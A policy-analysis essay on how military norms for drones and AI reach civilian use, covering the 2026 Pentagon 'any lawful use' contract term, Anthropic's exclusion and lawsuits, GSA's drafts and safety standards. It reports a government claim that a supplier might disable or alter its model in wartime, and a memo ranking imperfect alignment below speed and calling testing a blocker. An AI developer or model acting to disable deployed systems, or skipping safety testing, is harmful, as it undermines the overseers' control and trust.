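### Criminals and companies after Ukraine

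Criminals have copied the military use of drones as weapons more readily than police have. Mexican cartels were dropping explosives from commercial drones before 2022, and Islamic State had done so in Iraq before that. The practice therefore did not originate in the war in Ukraine, though cartels may be learning better skills there. In 2025 news outlets reported that Mexican intelligence had warned Ukraine that cartel members were joining its foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. If the warning was accurate, these recruits went to war specifically to bring a military capability home.

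In August 2025 a drone attack brought down a police helicopter in Colombia and killed 13 officers. Criminals have adopted drones as a cheap way to attack from a distance, but public accounts of such attacks generally describe human pilots, not drones that choose their own targets.

There is much less evidence of civilian products from firms founded for the war. Their most promising product is probably navigation without GPS, which could help airlines and delivery companies near conflict zones, where GPS interference is common. But civilian engineers were already working on camera-based navigation, so civilian sales alone would not prove that the capability came from the war. Established companies have often moved towards military customers instead. Skydio stopped selling consumer drones in 2023 to focus on business, police and military customers.

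CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, so skills could spread to civilian life without new products. Veterans may also bring home habits about when to use drones, much as a former Marine brought military habits to policing when he proposed the Los Angeles SWAT team. Vincent reports that the US armed services are to create career fields for robotics under Pentagon plans, which could increase the number of veterans with these skills and habits.

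Secrecy, another military norm, could affect civilian researchers who never work on drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that civilian AI is so easy to adapt for weapons that governments may restrict what researchers publish and where they travel. This is mostly a forecast, although export controls on AI chips already exist.

### Axon's drone with a stun weapon

The clearest proposal to arm a civilian drone in the United States came from Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. In early 2022 the company asked its ethics board of outside experts about a small trial of police drones carrying Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to put such drones in schools on 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

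Smith argued that a drone could reach a gunman within seconds and stop him without killing him. He proposed that a human operator make every decision to use force, so the drone would have had little autonomy in targeting. The board objected that Axon had bypassed it, that the plan would put constant surveillance in schools, and that the drone had no realistic chance of preventing such shootings. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's 12 members resigned.

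Axon said it had paused its plan for drones in schools, not cancelled it. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for searching buildings. The closest thing to a revival of the school plan came from another company, Campus Guardian Angel in Texas. Its drones wait inside a school, and remote pilots can fly them at a gunman to distract him, pepper-spray him or ram him. Florida agreed in 2025 to fund a trial in three school districts. The company's chief executive has cited the success of small drones in Ukraine, so this is a plausible case of return flow, though the idea could have arisen without the war. In 2014 a South African firm was already selling a drone that fired pepper balls at crowds, and it said a mining company had ordered 25.

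### What limits choosing and applying force

| Function | Civilian use so far | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Common in consumer, police and border equipment | Software, with a person checking when it matters |
| Following | Common in consumer drones since 2016 | A person picks the subject |
| Choosing | Sensors sometimes influence where police drones go | Officers decide whom to stop |
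| Applying force | Criminal attacks, and a few systems for police, schools and private guards | A remote pilot |

American law restricts the use of force from drones but does not ban it completely. A 2018 federal law bans flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator approves, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but after police lobbied against a complete ban, the final law did not ban less lethal ones such as Tasers. Police everywhere in the country also need a constitutional justification for using force against a particular person, which would be hard to provide if a machine had chosen the person for reasons no officer could explain.

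Liability differs more sharply between military and civilian use. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that sold an armed drone to a school could not normally rely on this defence. If the drone attacked a pupil instead of a gunman, the pupil's family could sue the company, and probably the school too. An 80 percent success rate is excellent for a cheap weapon, but it would badly weaken their defence in court.

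Most civilians also have little use for a drone that chooses which people to target. A film-maker wants to pick the subject, and police rarely face the jamming that makes remote piloting unreliable. The same autonomy sells well when the target is a weed. John Deere's farm sprayers, which came from agricultural engineering, use cameras to distinguish weeds from crops and spray only the weeds, without asking the farmer about each plant. Civilian companies can therefore build machines that choose and act by themselves, and the main obstacle to using them on people is what the law and customers will accept.

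Lawsuits and customers don't restrain cartels. Cartels have little reason to want autonomous drones while their pilots can control the ones they have, but that could change as police and prisons install more jammers. Last-stage guidance was designed to defeat jamming, and its parts and software come largely from the civilian market.

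## "Any lawful use": a Pentagon contract term proposed for civilian agencies

A contract term can carry a norm from the military to civilian agencies without any transfer of technology. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. Eight weeks later the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the federal government, proposed a similar term for its own AI purchases. GSA withdrew it in June.

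Companies that sell language models publish usage policies that forbid some lawful uses. An "any lawful use" term removes these limits. Its effect depends on how much the law permits. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. A supplier that forbids mass surveillance could refuse to let an agency use its model to combine such records into a profile of each person. Under an "any lawful use" term, it could refuse only if the profiling was illegal.

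### The Pentagon's order

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its leaders in an AI strategy memo to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. In the same paragraph, it rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days.

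Most of the memo is about speed. It directed officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and treated delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Someone with these priorities would see a supplier's usage policy as another obstacle.

Usage policies were a civilian norm that had entered the armed forces with civilian models. The memo was an attempt to keep the models' capabilities while removing those policies. Civil aviation had similarly adopted GPS from the military without adopting the military's tolerance for risk.

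### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its model Claude was already running on classified networks. The company accepted most military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. Its two exceptions were mass surveillance of Americans and powering fully autonomous weapons.

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop both exceptions. If it refused, he might designate the company a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, pointing out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

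Anthropic justified the surveillance exception by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government could already buy scattered records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and AI could now assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. For the weapons exception, Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough. It did not rule out fully autonomous weapons forever, and it offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable.

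The Pentagon replied that it wanted to do neither and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It mainly objected to the principle that a private company could decide how the armed forces operate. Officials also worried that, in unclear cases, a commander might have to ask a supplier for permission during an emergency.

If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the exceptions would have restricted it little outside unclear cases, but those could be common. A drone that follows a truck after losing contact with its pilot is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but a supplier might disagree. The claim that existing law was enough is weaker for weapons than for surveillance, because no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. For weapons, then, "any lawful use" partly means any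 use that the Pentagon's own policy permits.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. GSA removed Anthropic from its main contract schedule the same day. A dispute over military contract terms therefore affected civilian agencies within hours, although none had complained publicly about their own contract terms. Hegseth also said that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have extended the penalty to the commercial market. The formal designation in early March was narrower and applied to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

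OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After public criticism, the two sides added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. So a supplier could accept the lawful-use term and still negotiate some limits.

### Two courts

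Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. In one case, in a federal trial court in California, the government argued that a company with such strong objections might disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic said it could not do this once Claude was running on the military's systems.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on which side seems likely to win. She found that the government had probably punished the company illegally for publicly criticising the Pentagon. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the injunction as covering both the threats and the punitive measures.

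The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the other law. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The immediate result was that Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could use Claude.

A customer can normally insist on a contract term and buy elsewhere if the seller refuses. The dispute in court was over whether the government could also punish the seller for refusing "any lawful use". Neither of these decisions depended on whether the Pentagon may demand that term.

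### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA released its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic. The text is dated February 2026, so officials were probably writing it during the dispute. The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

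A supplier can enforce its usage policy in several ways, and the draft treated them differently:

- It can suspend a customer's account. An irrevocable licence would have made this much harder.
- It can run a filter that blocks certain requests, or give the model standing instructions to decline them. The ban on refusals seems aimed at these methods.
- It can train the model to decline. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, so it left this method partly intact.

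Suppose an immigration agency asked a model to list the home addresses of people who had posted about a protest, and that this was legal. The supplier could not have used a filter to block the request on policy grounds. But if the model declined because of its training, the supplier would not have had to change the model. In practice, the two could be hard to tell apart, because a company that forbids a use may enforce the rule through both training and filters.

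The draft clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial agreement and made resellers responsible for the developer's compliance. A company that resold Claude or Gemini to an agency would have had to promise that the model would not refuse on policy grounds, even though the reseller controlled neither the model nor the policy.

Under the proposal, an agency and its supplier could have agreed to revise the licence terms for a particular order. A health agency, for instance, could have accepted a supplier's ban on surveillance. But the ban would have required the agency's consent, whereas under an ordinary commercial licence the supplier's restrictions apply unless the customer negotiates them away.

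The draft could also have applied well beyond federal civilian agencies. It defined "Government" as any body with legal authority to buy through GSA under two sections of federal law. The armed forces also buy through GSA, and one of the two sections lets state and local governments buy information technology from its contract schedules. A city police department might therefore have acquired the lawful-purpose licence by ordering from GSA, without its council debating the term.

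### What replaced it

GSA published a new draft on 17 June that dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals based on supplier policy. The new wording would let the government use a model only for the contract's purpose and within its scope of work, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA also changed the clause's title, which referred to safeguarding AI systems in March and to safeguarding data within large language models in June.

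GSA then issued the final clause without waiting for formal rulemaking. It adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Officials could use the clause at once, and it took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
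| Coverage | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's purpose and scope of work | Probably close to June |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Banned, with no duty to retrain the model | No ban | Probably no ban |
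| Ideology | The model must be neutral and nonpartisan | No partisan or ideological judgments built into the model | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; the government may test for ideological content |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The "probably" entries are inferences. Will's detailed account of what changed after June does not mention a return of the lawful-purpose licence. The reaction from civil liberties groups would also be odd if the licence had returned. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final terms a significant improvement on earlier drafts.

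Even the narrower licence might override some usage policies. Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final clause, when it applies, takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service. If an agency's contract covers analysis of location data that the supplier's policy forbids, and the final licence resembles the June one, the agency could argue that the contract's scope prevails. The outcome would depend on the contract's wording, and a careful supplier would settle the matter before signing. The main difference from March is that an agency that bought a model to answer questions about benefits would need a new agreement to use it to investigate claimants.

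The final clause keeps much of the March draft that had nothing to do with lawful use, including terms that any large customer, military or civilian, might want. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes one such term, which requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a replacement model before the old one is withdrawn, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Contractors must also still report within seven days if they find that a change has materially weakened a model's guardrails or made its answers less truthful, and they must let agencies run their own automated tests on the working system.

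These rights still give officials some influence over how a model behaves. They can stop using a model whenever they like and can test it for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the phrase to reject companies over content they dislike. Anex-Ries thinks the clause leaves a little room for an official to try to coerce a supplier, though less than earlier versions. The influence is commercial, since an agency can threaten to stop using a model but can't demand that it answer every lawful request.

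### Why GSA dropped the term

GSA did not publish a specific reason for removing the lawful-purpose licence. It attributed the June revisions as a whole to comments on the first draft. After the final clause appeared, a spokesperson told Will that the agency was trying to reduce duplicative compliance burdens and "improve commercial workability".

Companies' comments suggest more concern about intellectual property and cost than about the ethics of surveillance or weapons. Wiley reported in March that GSA had delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April. Its alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), listed broad intellectual property provisions first among the significant terms. The government would have owned data connected with a system and even "enhancements" to it. The contractors' association PSC (2026) later welcomed the narrower licence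 and the protection of contractors' intellectual property as parts of the same improvement.

An unlimited licence would have worried even a company that did not care how agencies used its model. A firm might price a model for a few hundred clerks who summarise letters, then find that the agency had the right to build it into every system it ran. The firm could not have cancelled the licence and might have had to pay for safeguards and legal advice for uses it had not expected. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, list the unlimited licence among industry's criticisms of the March draft.

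It was also unusual by civilian standards. Federal purchasing rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licences offered to the public, if these are consistent with federal law and meet the agency's needs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that even the June version departed from commercial practice. The agency had reason to consider the objection because the coalition's members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts.

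The summer comments can't directly explain why the term fell, because GSA had already removed it, but they show what companies still objected to. BSA, a software trade association, opposed the intellectual property provisions and the "unbiased AI principles", the rules against ideological models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major concerns about those principles and about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. A company can support broad government use of AI and still dislike the government's purchasing terms. Palantir sells to both the Army and ICE and might have been expected to welcome fewer limits on its customers, but it wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

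The litigation may explain the change, but only the timing supports this. Judge Lin issued her injunction while GSA was still accepting comments, and GSA's lawyers may have wanted to avoid a clause that seemed to continue the dispute. But the injunction did not require the change, because it concerned the punishment of one company rather than the terms agencies could offer everyone.

Commenters may also have opposed the term because they wanted to preserve use restrictions. AI developers had an interest in keeping their own policies enforceable, and they could have presented this as an intellectual property concern, which sounds less political. The known objections are consistent with both motives, because a company that keeps control of its licence also keeps control of its usage policy.

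GSA may also have given up the lawful-purpose licence because it could do so without disobeying anyone. The Pentagon's memo bound only the Pentagon. The rules against ideological models drew more sustained opposition, but parts of them lasted into the final clause. An executive order of July 2025 requires all agencies to buy models that follow the "unbiased AI principles", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that there was only so much GSA could do about them.

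The most likely explanation is therefore that suppliers found the licence too broad for ordinary commercial reasons and that no order obliged GSA to defend it. This inference rests on the objections and the timing, and GSA's internal discussions could contradict it.

### The June memorandum and the October agreement

In the same month that GSA retreated, the White House issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for national security. It required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so they could adopt new models quickly, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. It gave White House officials 90 days to plan for enough computing power, including high-security facilities and a test range. It also required the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of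 Energy to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI.

NSPM-11 extended part of the January memo's approach, its emphasis on speed, beyond the Pentagon. Some of the organisations it covers, such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy, are run by civilians, but they do national security work, and the Energy Department builds the country's nuclear warheads. The memorandum is therefore better evidence that military purchasing habits spread among national security agencies than that they reach the rest of the civilian government.

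Most civilian agencies instead buy commercial AI through GSA's OneGov agreements, which set one price for the whole federal government. Anthropic offered them Claude for $1 per user and extended the offer's end date from September to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Under a new arrangement reported on 27 October, agencies get 40 percent off when they pay for Claude by the amount of text it processes, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

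Eight months after GSA removed Anthropic from its schedule, GSA was advertising the company's products at a discount, so Anthropic did not permanently lose the civilian government as a customer by refusing the Pentagon's term. The discount agreement came eight days after the final clause took effect, which fits the view that the clause does not impose "any lawful use". This is weak evidence, because a discount does not show which restrictions apply to an agency's use of the model, and the parties could have negotiated special terms.

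### Whether the norm migrated

The Pentagon's wording came before GSA's, but civilian agencies had also run into the conflict behind it. In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because its policy prohibited some kinds of surveillance. The FBI, the Secret Service and ICE were among the agencies affected. Civilian officials therefore had their own reason to want such a term, and GSA might have proposed one without the Pentagon's example.

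No public document shows that GSA's drafters took the term from the January memo, so the route between the two texts is also uncertain. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that the lawful-purpose wording was one of the conditions Anthropic had objected to, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Both law firms are drawing a reasonable connection from outside.

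Both texts combine a demand for lawful use with a rule against ideological models and a plan to test for objectivity, which makes coincidence less likely. But the rule against ideological models came from the 2025 executive order, which applied to civilian and military agencies alike. The White House may have influenced both texts, in which case GSA did not need to copy the Pentagon. Older defence contracting is another possible source. For decades, military contracts have included "government purpose rights", which let the government use certain technical data and software for any purpose of its own, but not for commercial ones.

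The term fails another part of the test for migration, because there is no sign that it ever took effect in GSA's standard clause. GSA withdrew the draft containing it after less than 15 weeks, three weeks before the Pentagon's own deadline for putting the language into military contracts. A norm of this kind can spread quickly because officials only have to copy a sentence, but suppliers can object to the sentence before anyone has signed it. By contrast, police departments had been using surplus rifles for years before anyone could assess their effects.

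The norm also contained less military risk tolerance than its origin suggests. It determines whether the supplier or the law sets the limits on a system, and the law treats an army and a civilian agency differently. The Pentagon may lawfully use AI to help kill enemy soldiers, but a tax office with the same contract term could do nothing comparable. The gap between what the law allows and what a supplier's usage policy allows matters most for agencies such as ICE, which can lawfully search large amounts of personal data and use force against the people they find.

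Suppliers' usage policies are an imperfect safeguard, because a company can change its policy without a public vote and voters can't remove its executives. Congress could ban particular uses for every agency and supplier, which would make an "any lawful use" term much less important. Until it does, a usage policy can be the only rule against some forms of surveillance.

Zava recommends that businesses copy other parts of GSA's clause by asking their AI suppliers for a trial period before a model is replaced, the right to run their own tests and written proof that the supplier has deleted their data. The recommendation does not include a lawful-use licence. A business would also struggle to get one, because it has less bargaining power than the federal government and the supplier could lose more in reputation than it gained in sales.

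A customer can avoid a supplier's control by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer may still attach conditions to the licence, but it can't see or filter the customer's requests or switch the model off. An agency could therefore get most of the practical effect of "any lawful use" without negotiating for it, although its model would be some months behind the best commercial ones.

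## Safety standards and how much risk is accepted

Safety standards concern how often an AI system may fail and how much harm its failures may do, whereas "any lawful use" concerns what a customer may do with the system. Armed forces have influenced how civilians manage the risk of failure for more than 70 years, mainly by writing down methods for finding dangers before they cause accidents. But some researchers now fear that armed forces in a hurry will accept unreliable AI, and that civilians will then accept it too.

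### Failure analysis, from munitions to cars

In 1949 the US military published a procedure for working out in advance how equipment could fail. Engineers now call it failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In the form that industry adopted, a team goes through a design part by part:

1. It lists the ways in which the part could fail.
2. It works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system.
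3. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it would be to detect in time.
4. It multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest results first.

Multiplying the scores can rank a minor fault above a dangerous one. Suppose a brake hose that might burst scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, which makes 60. A door panel that rattles scores 3, 7 and 4, which makes 84, so the team would fix the rattle first. In 2019, carmakers replaced the multiplication with a table that gives more weight to severity. Teams using FMEA also assess failures one at a time, so they can miss an accident that happens only when two occur together.

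NASA used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the Apollo programme, and an engineers' society published a version for civil aviation in 1967. ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019) credits Ford with introducing it to the car industry because of safety concerns about its Pinto. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that histories of the method are inconsistent, and that some say Ford created it in 1977 although Ford and Toyota were both already using it. *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995) reports that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors released a shared manual in 1993 and soon revised it into an industry standard. Hospitals have since adapted the method too. The civilian versions have remained in use since the Pentagon cancelled its own standard in 1998 without replacing it.

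FMEA passes the first three parts of the test for migration. Civilian engineers would probably have developed something similar on their own, because anyone who designs a brake has to think about how it might fail. But military and space contracts gave many companies the same worksheet and vocabulary decades before carmakers agreed on theirs.

### A risk matrix applied to a driverless truck

FMEA finds possible failures but does not settle who decides whether to live with them. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, does. It dates from 1969, and the edition still in use is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), with a later amendment. Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability, and look up the combination in a matrix:

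| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable (1 in 100 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

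The numbers are the standard's examples, and a programme can set its own. "Catastrophic" includes any accident that could kill someone.

A hypothetical driverless army supply truck has vision software that sometimes fails to recognise a person at night. This failure could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. If engineers estimate a 1 in 500 chance that a truck will hit someone this way during its service life, the probability is occasional and the risk is High. An army with 1,000 of these trucks should expect two such accidents.

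The engineers then add a separate radar brake that catches 95 percent of the software's misses. The chance falls to 1 in 10,000, which counts as remote, and the risk falls to Serious. Reaching Medium would require a chance below 1 in a million, so the brake would have to miss fewer than one in 2,000 of the people the software misses.

Someone must formally accept whatever risk remains. The more serious the risk, the more senior that person has to be:

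- **High:** the top acquisition official of the armed service.
- **Serious:** the executive who oversees a group of related programmes.
- **Medium or Low:** the manager of the truck programme.

A representative of the soldiers who will use the truck must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but pedestrians have no representative in that decision.

The hardest step with AI is estimating a probability such as 1 in 500. Engineers can use failure records for a brake hose, but a vision system may fail in conditions that nobody has tested. The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has rather than how likely it is to fail. A program that steers a truck with nobody able to intervene requires the most demanding analysis and testing, and if developers skip that work, the risk counts as High. That work includes analysing the code, which is much less informative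 for a neural network because its behaviour depends mostly on its training. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work on this problem by the safety office of the US Army's aviation and missile command.

The matrix has no box that forbids a system. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so an impatient official could accept far more risk under the same standard. That official may also be close to the work. A supplement issued in May by the Department of the Air Force (2026) allows the commander of one test complex to accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside the complex. The commander then has five working days to notify two safety offices.

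Civil aviation regulators adopted severity categories from the military standard, but not the military's way of accepting risk. Instead, they require an airliner's designers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Safety methods now also pass from civilian to military use. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how military engineers can use a car-safety standard to fill in what MIL-STD-882 leaves vague, such as which precautions suit which level of risk. The Pentagon has considered replacing its own standard. According to conference slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2023), reviewers identified 31 non-government standards as possible replacements. A replacement had to meet ten criteria, including a requirement for formal acceptance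 of risk. NDIA slides from the following year list 62 gaps in the existing standard and describe plans for a possible new edition, which suggests that none of the 31 was good enough.

### From Camp Detrick to AI Safety Levels

The safety policy of an AI company can be traced, more loosely, to the US Army's biological weapons programme. Microbiologists worried about infecting themselves long before the Army did. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, Robert Koch handled dangerous cultures in a glazed box with oilcloth sleeves in the 19th century. But by the 1950s the Army's laboratories at Camp Detrick, Maryland, had 25 to 30 people working on safety, the largest such group up to that time.

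*A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Barbeito and Kruse, who had both worked at Detrick, describes this group's work. In one accident, a dropped glass dish infected five people with tularaemia, and two of them fell ill. Investigators re-enacted the accident by dropping 20 dishes of a supposedly harmless bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, and recovered it from the air in a hallway 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released less of the bacterium, so Detrick switched to plastic. The staff also developed ventilated suits and sealed cabinets with filtered air. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses still rely on both kinds of equipment.

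Detrick's methods reached civilians through meetings. The first, in April 1955, brought together 14 people from three Army sites, all of whom needed a secret clearance. The organisers added unclassified sessions in 1957, and a safety director from the Department of Agriculture was the first outsider to attend. By 1966 people from universities, hospitals and private companies were also attending, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

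The weapons programme was much less careful with the public than with its staff. In September 1950 a Navy ship sprayed *Serratia marcescens* over San Francisco to learn how a biological attack would spread. Nobody told the residents. Doctors later recognised that the bacterium can infect vulnerable people. Civilian laboratories adopted Detrick's cabinets and procedures, but not its willingness to experiment on the public.

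Civilian health agencies, not the Army, turned these practices into the four biosafety levels, which they set out in a joint manual in 1984. In September 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them:

| Level | Biosafety | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, but little practical help to an attacker |
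| 3 | Serious diseases that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously |
| 4 | Deadly diseases that often have no treatment, such as Ebola | Left for later definition |

Both systems require stronger containment for more dangerous things. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a model for the first time, before it had established that the model needed them. The protections made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked requests for help with biological and similar weapons.

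The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It now promises to consider a delay only under narrower conditions, including that it is ahead of its rivals. It kept the principle that more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards and added regular public reports on risk, but the safety levels have a smaller role. This seriously weakens the policy, because safety levels, like biosafety levels in a laboratory, are useful only if work cannot go ahead without the required protections.

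The military influenced AI Safety Levels only indirectly. Anthropic borrowed the name and structure from the biosafety levels of civilian health agencies, which had taken some of the equipment and practices from the Army. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote comparable policies without biosafety terms, so Anthropic would probably have written one even without the biosafety model.

In all three cases, civilians adopted military caution. This may partly be because cautious norms are better documented. Careful organisations write manuals, which others can copy and historians can find. Few organisations record how they cut corners, so careless habits could spread without leaving much evidence.

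### The argument that military urgency lowers civilian standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, offer a detailed argument that laxity could spread in this way. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Safety standards depend on a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone has to act. In a democracy, experts measure the risks and the public's representatives decide how much is tolerable.
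2. No public process has set such thresholds for AI.
3. AI companies and organisations concerned with AI safety have filled the gap themselves. They use fears of an arms race with China to justify rapid adoption, and they have given established safety terms weaker meanings.
4. Armed forces therefore adopt AI that would fail traditional safety tests.
5. Military standards set precedents for civilian ones, so lower thresholds could spread to areas such as policing, energy and border control.

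For the first premise, they cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. He proposed that nuclear power should never expose a person to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for a risk 10,000 times lower. Industry also uses safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective device may fail when needed. The truck's radar brake, which misses one person in 20, would qualify for the lowest of the four levels. A brake that missed fewer than one in 2,000 would qualify for the third.

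MIL-STD-882 fits this premise badly. It mostly determines which official has to sign off on a given risk, though Khlaaf and West cite it as a standard that sets thresholds for acceptable risk. Elected politicians oversee these officials, but the public does not deliberate about the risks of a particular truck.

The second premise is largely right, although regulators have set rules for particular uses of AI, such as driverless taxis. Company policies seldom contain numbers. Khlaaf and West object that Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to models not causing "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying how likely or how large a catastrophe would have to be to count. Biosafety levels also lack such numbers and still work reasonably well, but they can rely on decades of records of laboratory infections. AI companies have no comparable records for the catastrophes they worry about.

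Khlaaf and West also have a point about terminology. Engineers normally write a safety case to show that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's policy treated safety cases as a way to arrive at targets. This lets a developer set the targets its own system must meet. It is harder to show that talk of an arms race caused this change in usage. Companies may have chosen vague terms because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks.

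The third premise also complicates the idea of military influence, because under that premise lax standards begin in civilian companies. If the whole argument is correct, low safety thresholds spread from AI companies to armed forces, and then to police forces and power stations.

The last premise has the least support. FMEA and MIL-STD-882 show that military safety methods can spread, but the civilian industries that adopted them set their own risk limits. Khlaaf and West write that military and civilian precedents can influence each other, and the source they cite for the connection is a 2018 presentation on NATO's use of civil standards. They say that civilian regulators may lower a threshold because an army has done so, but they give no case in which this happened.

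### The Pentagon's case for speed

The fourth premise looked stronger after January 2026, when the Department of War told officials in its AI strategy memo to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The department also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and asked officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

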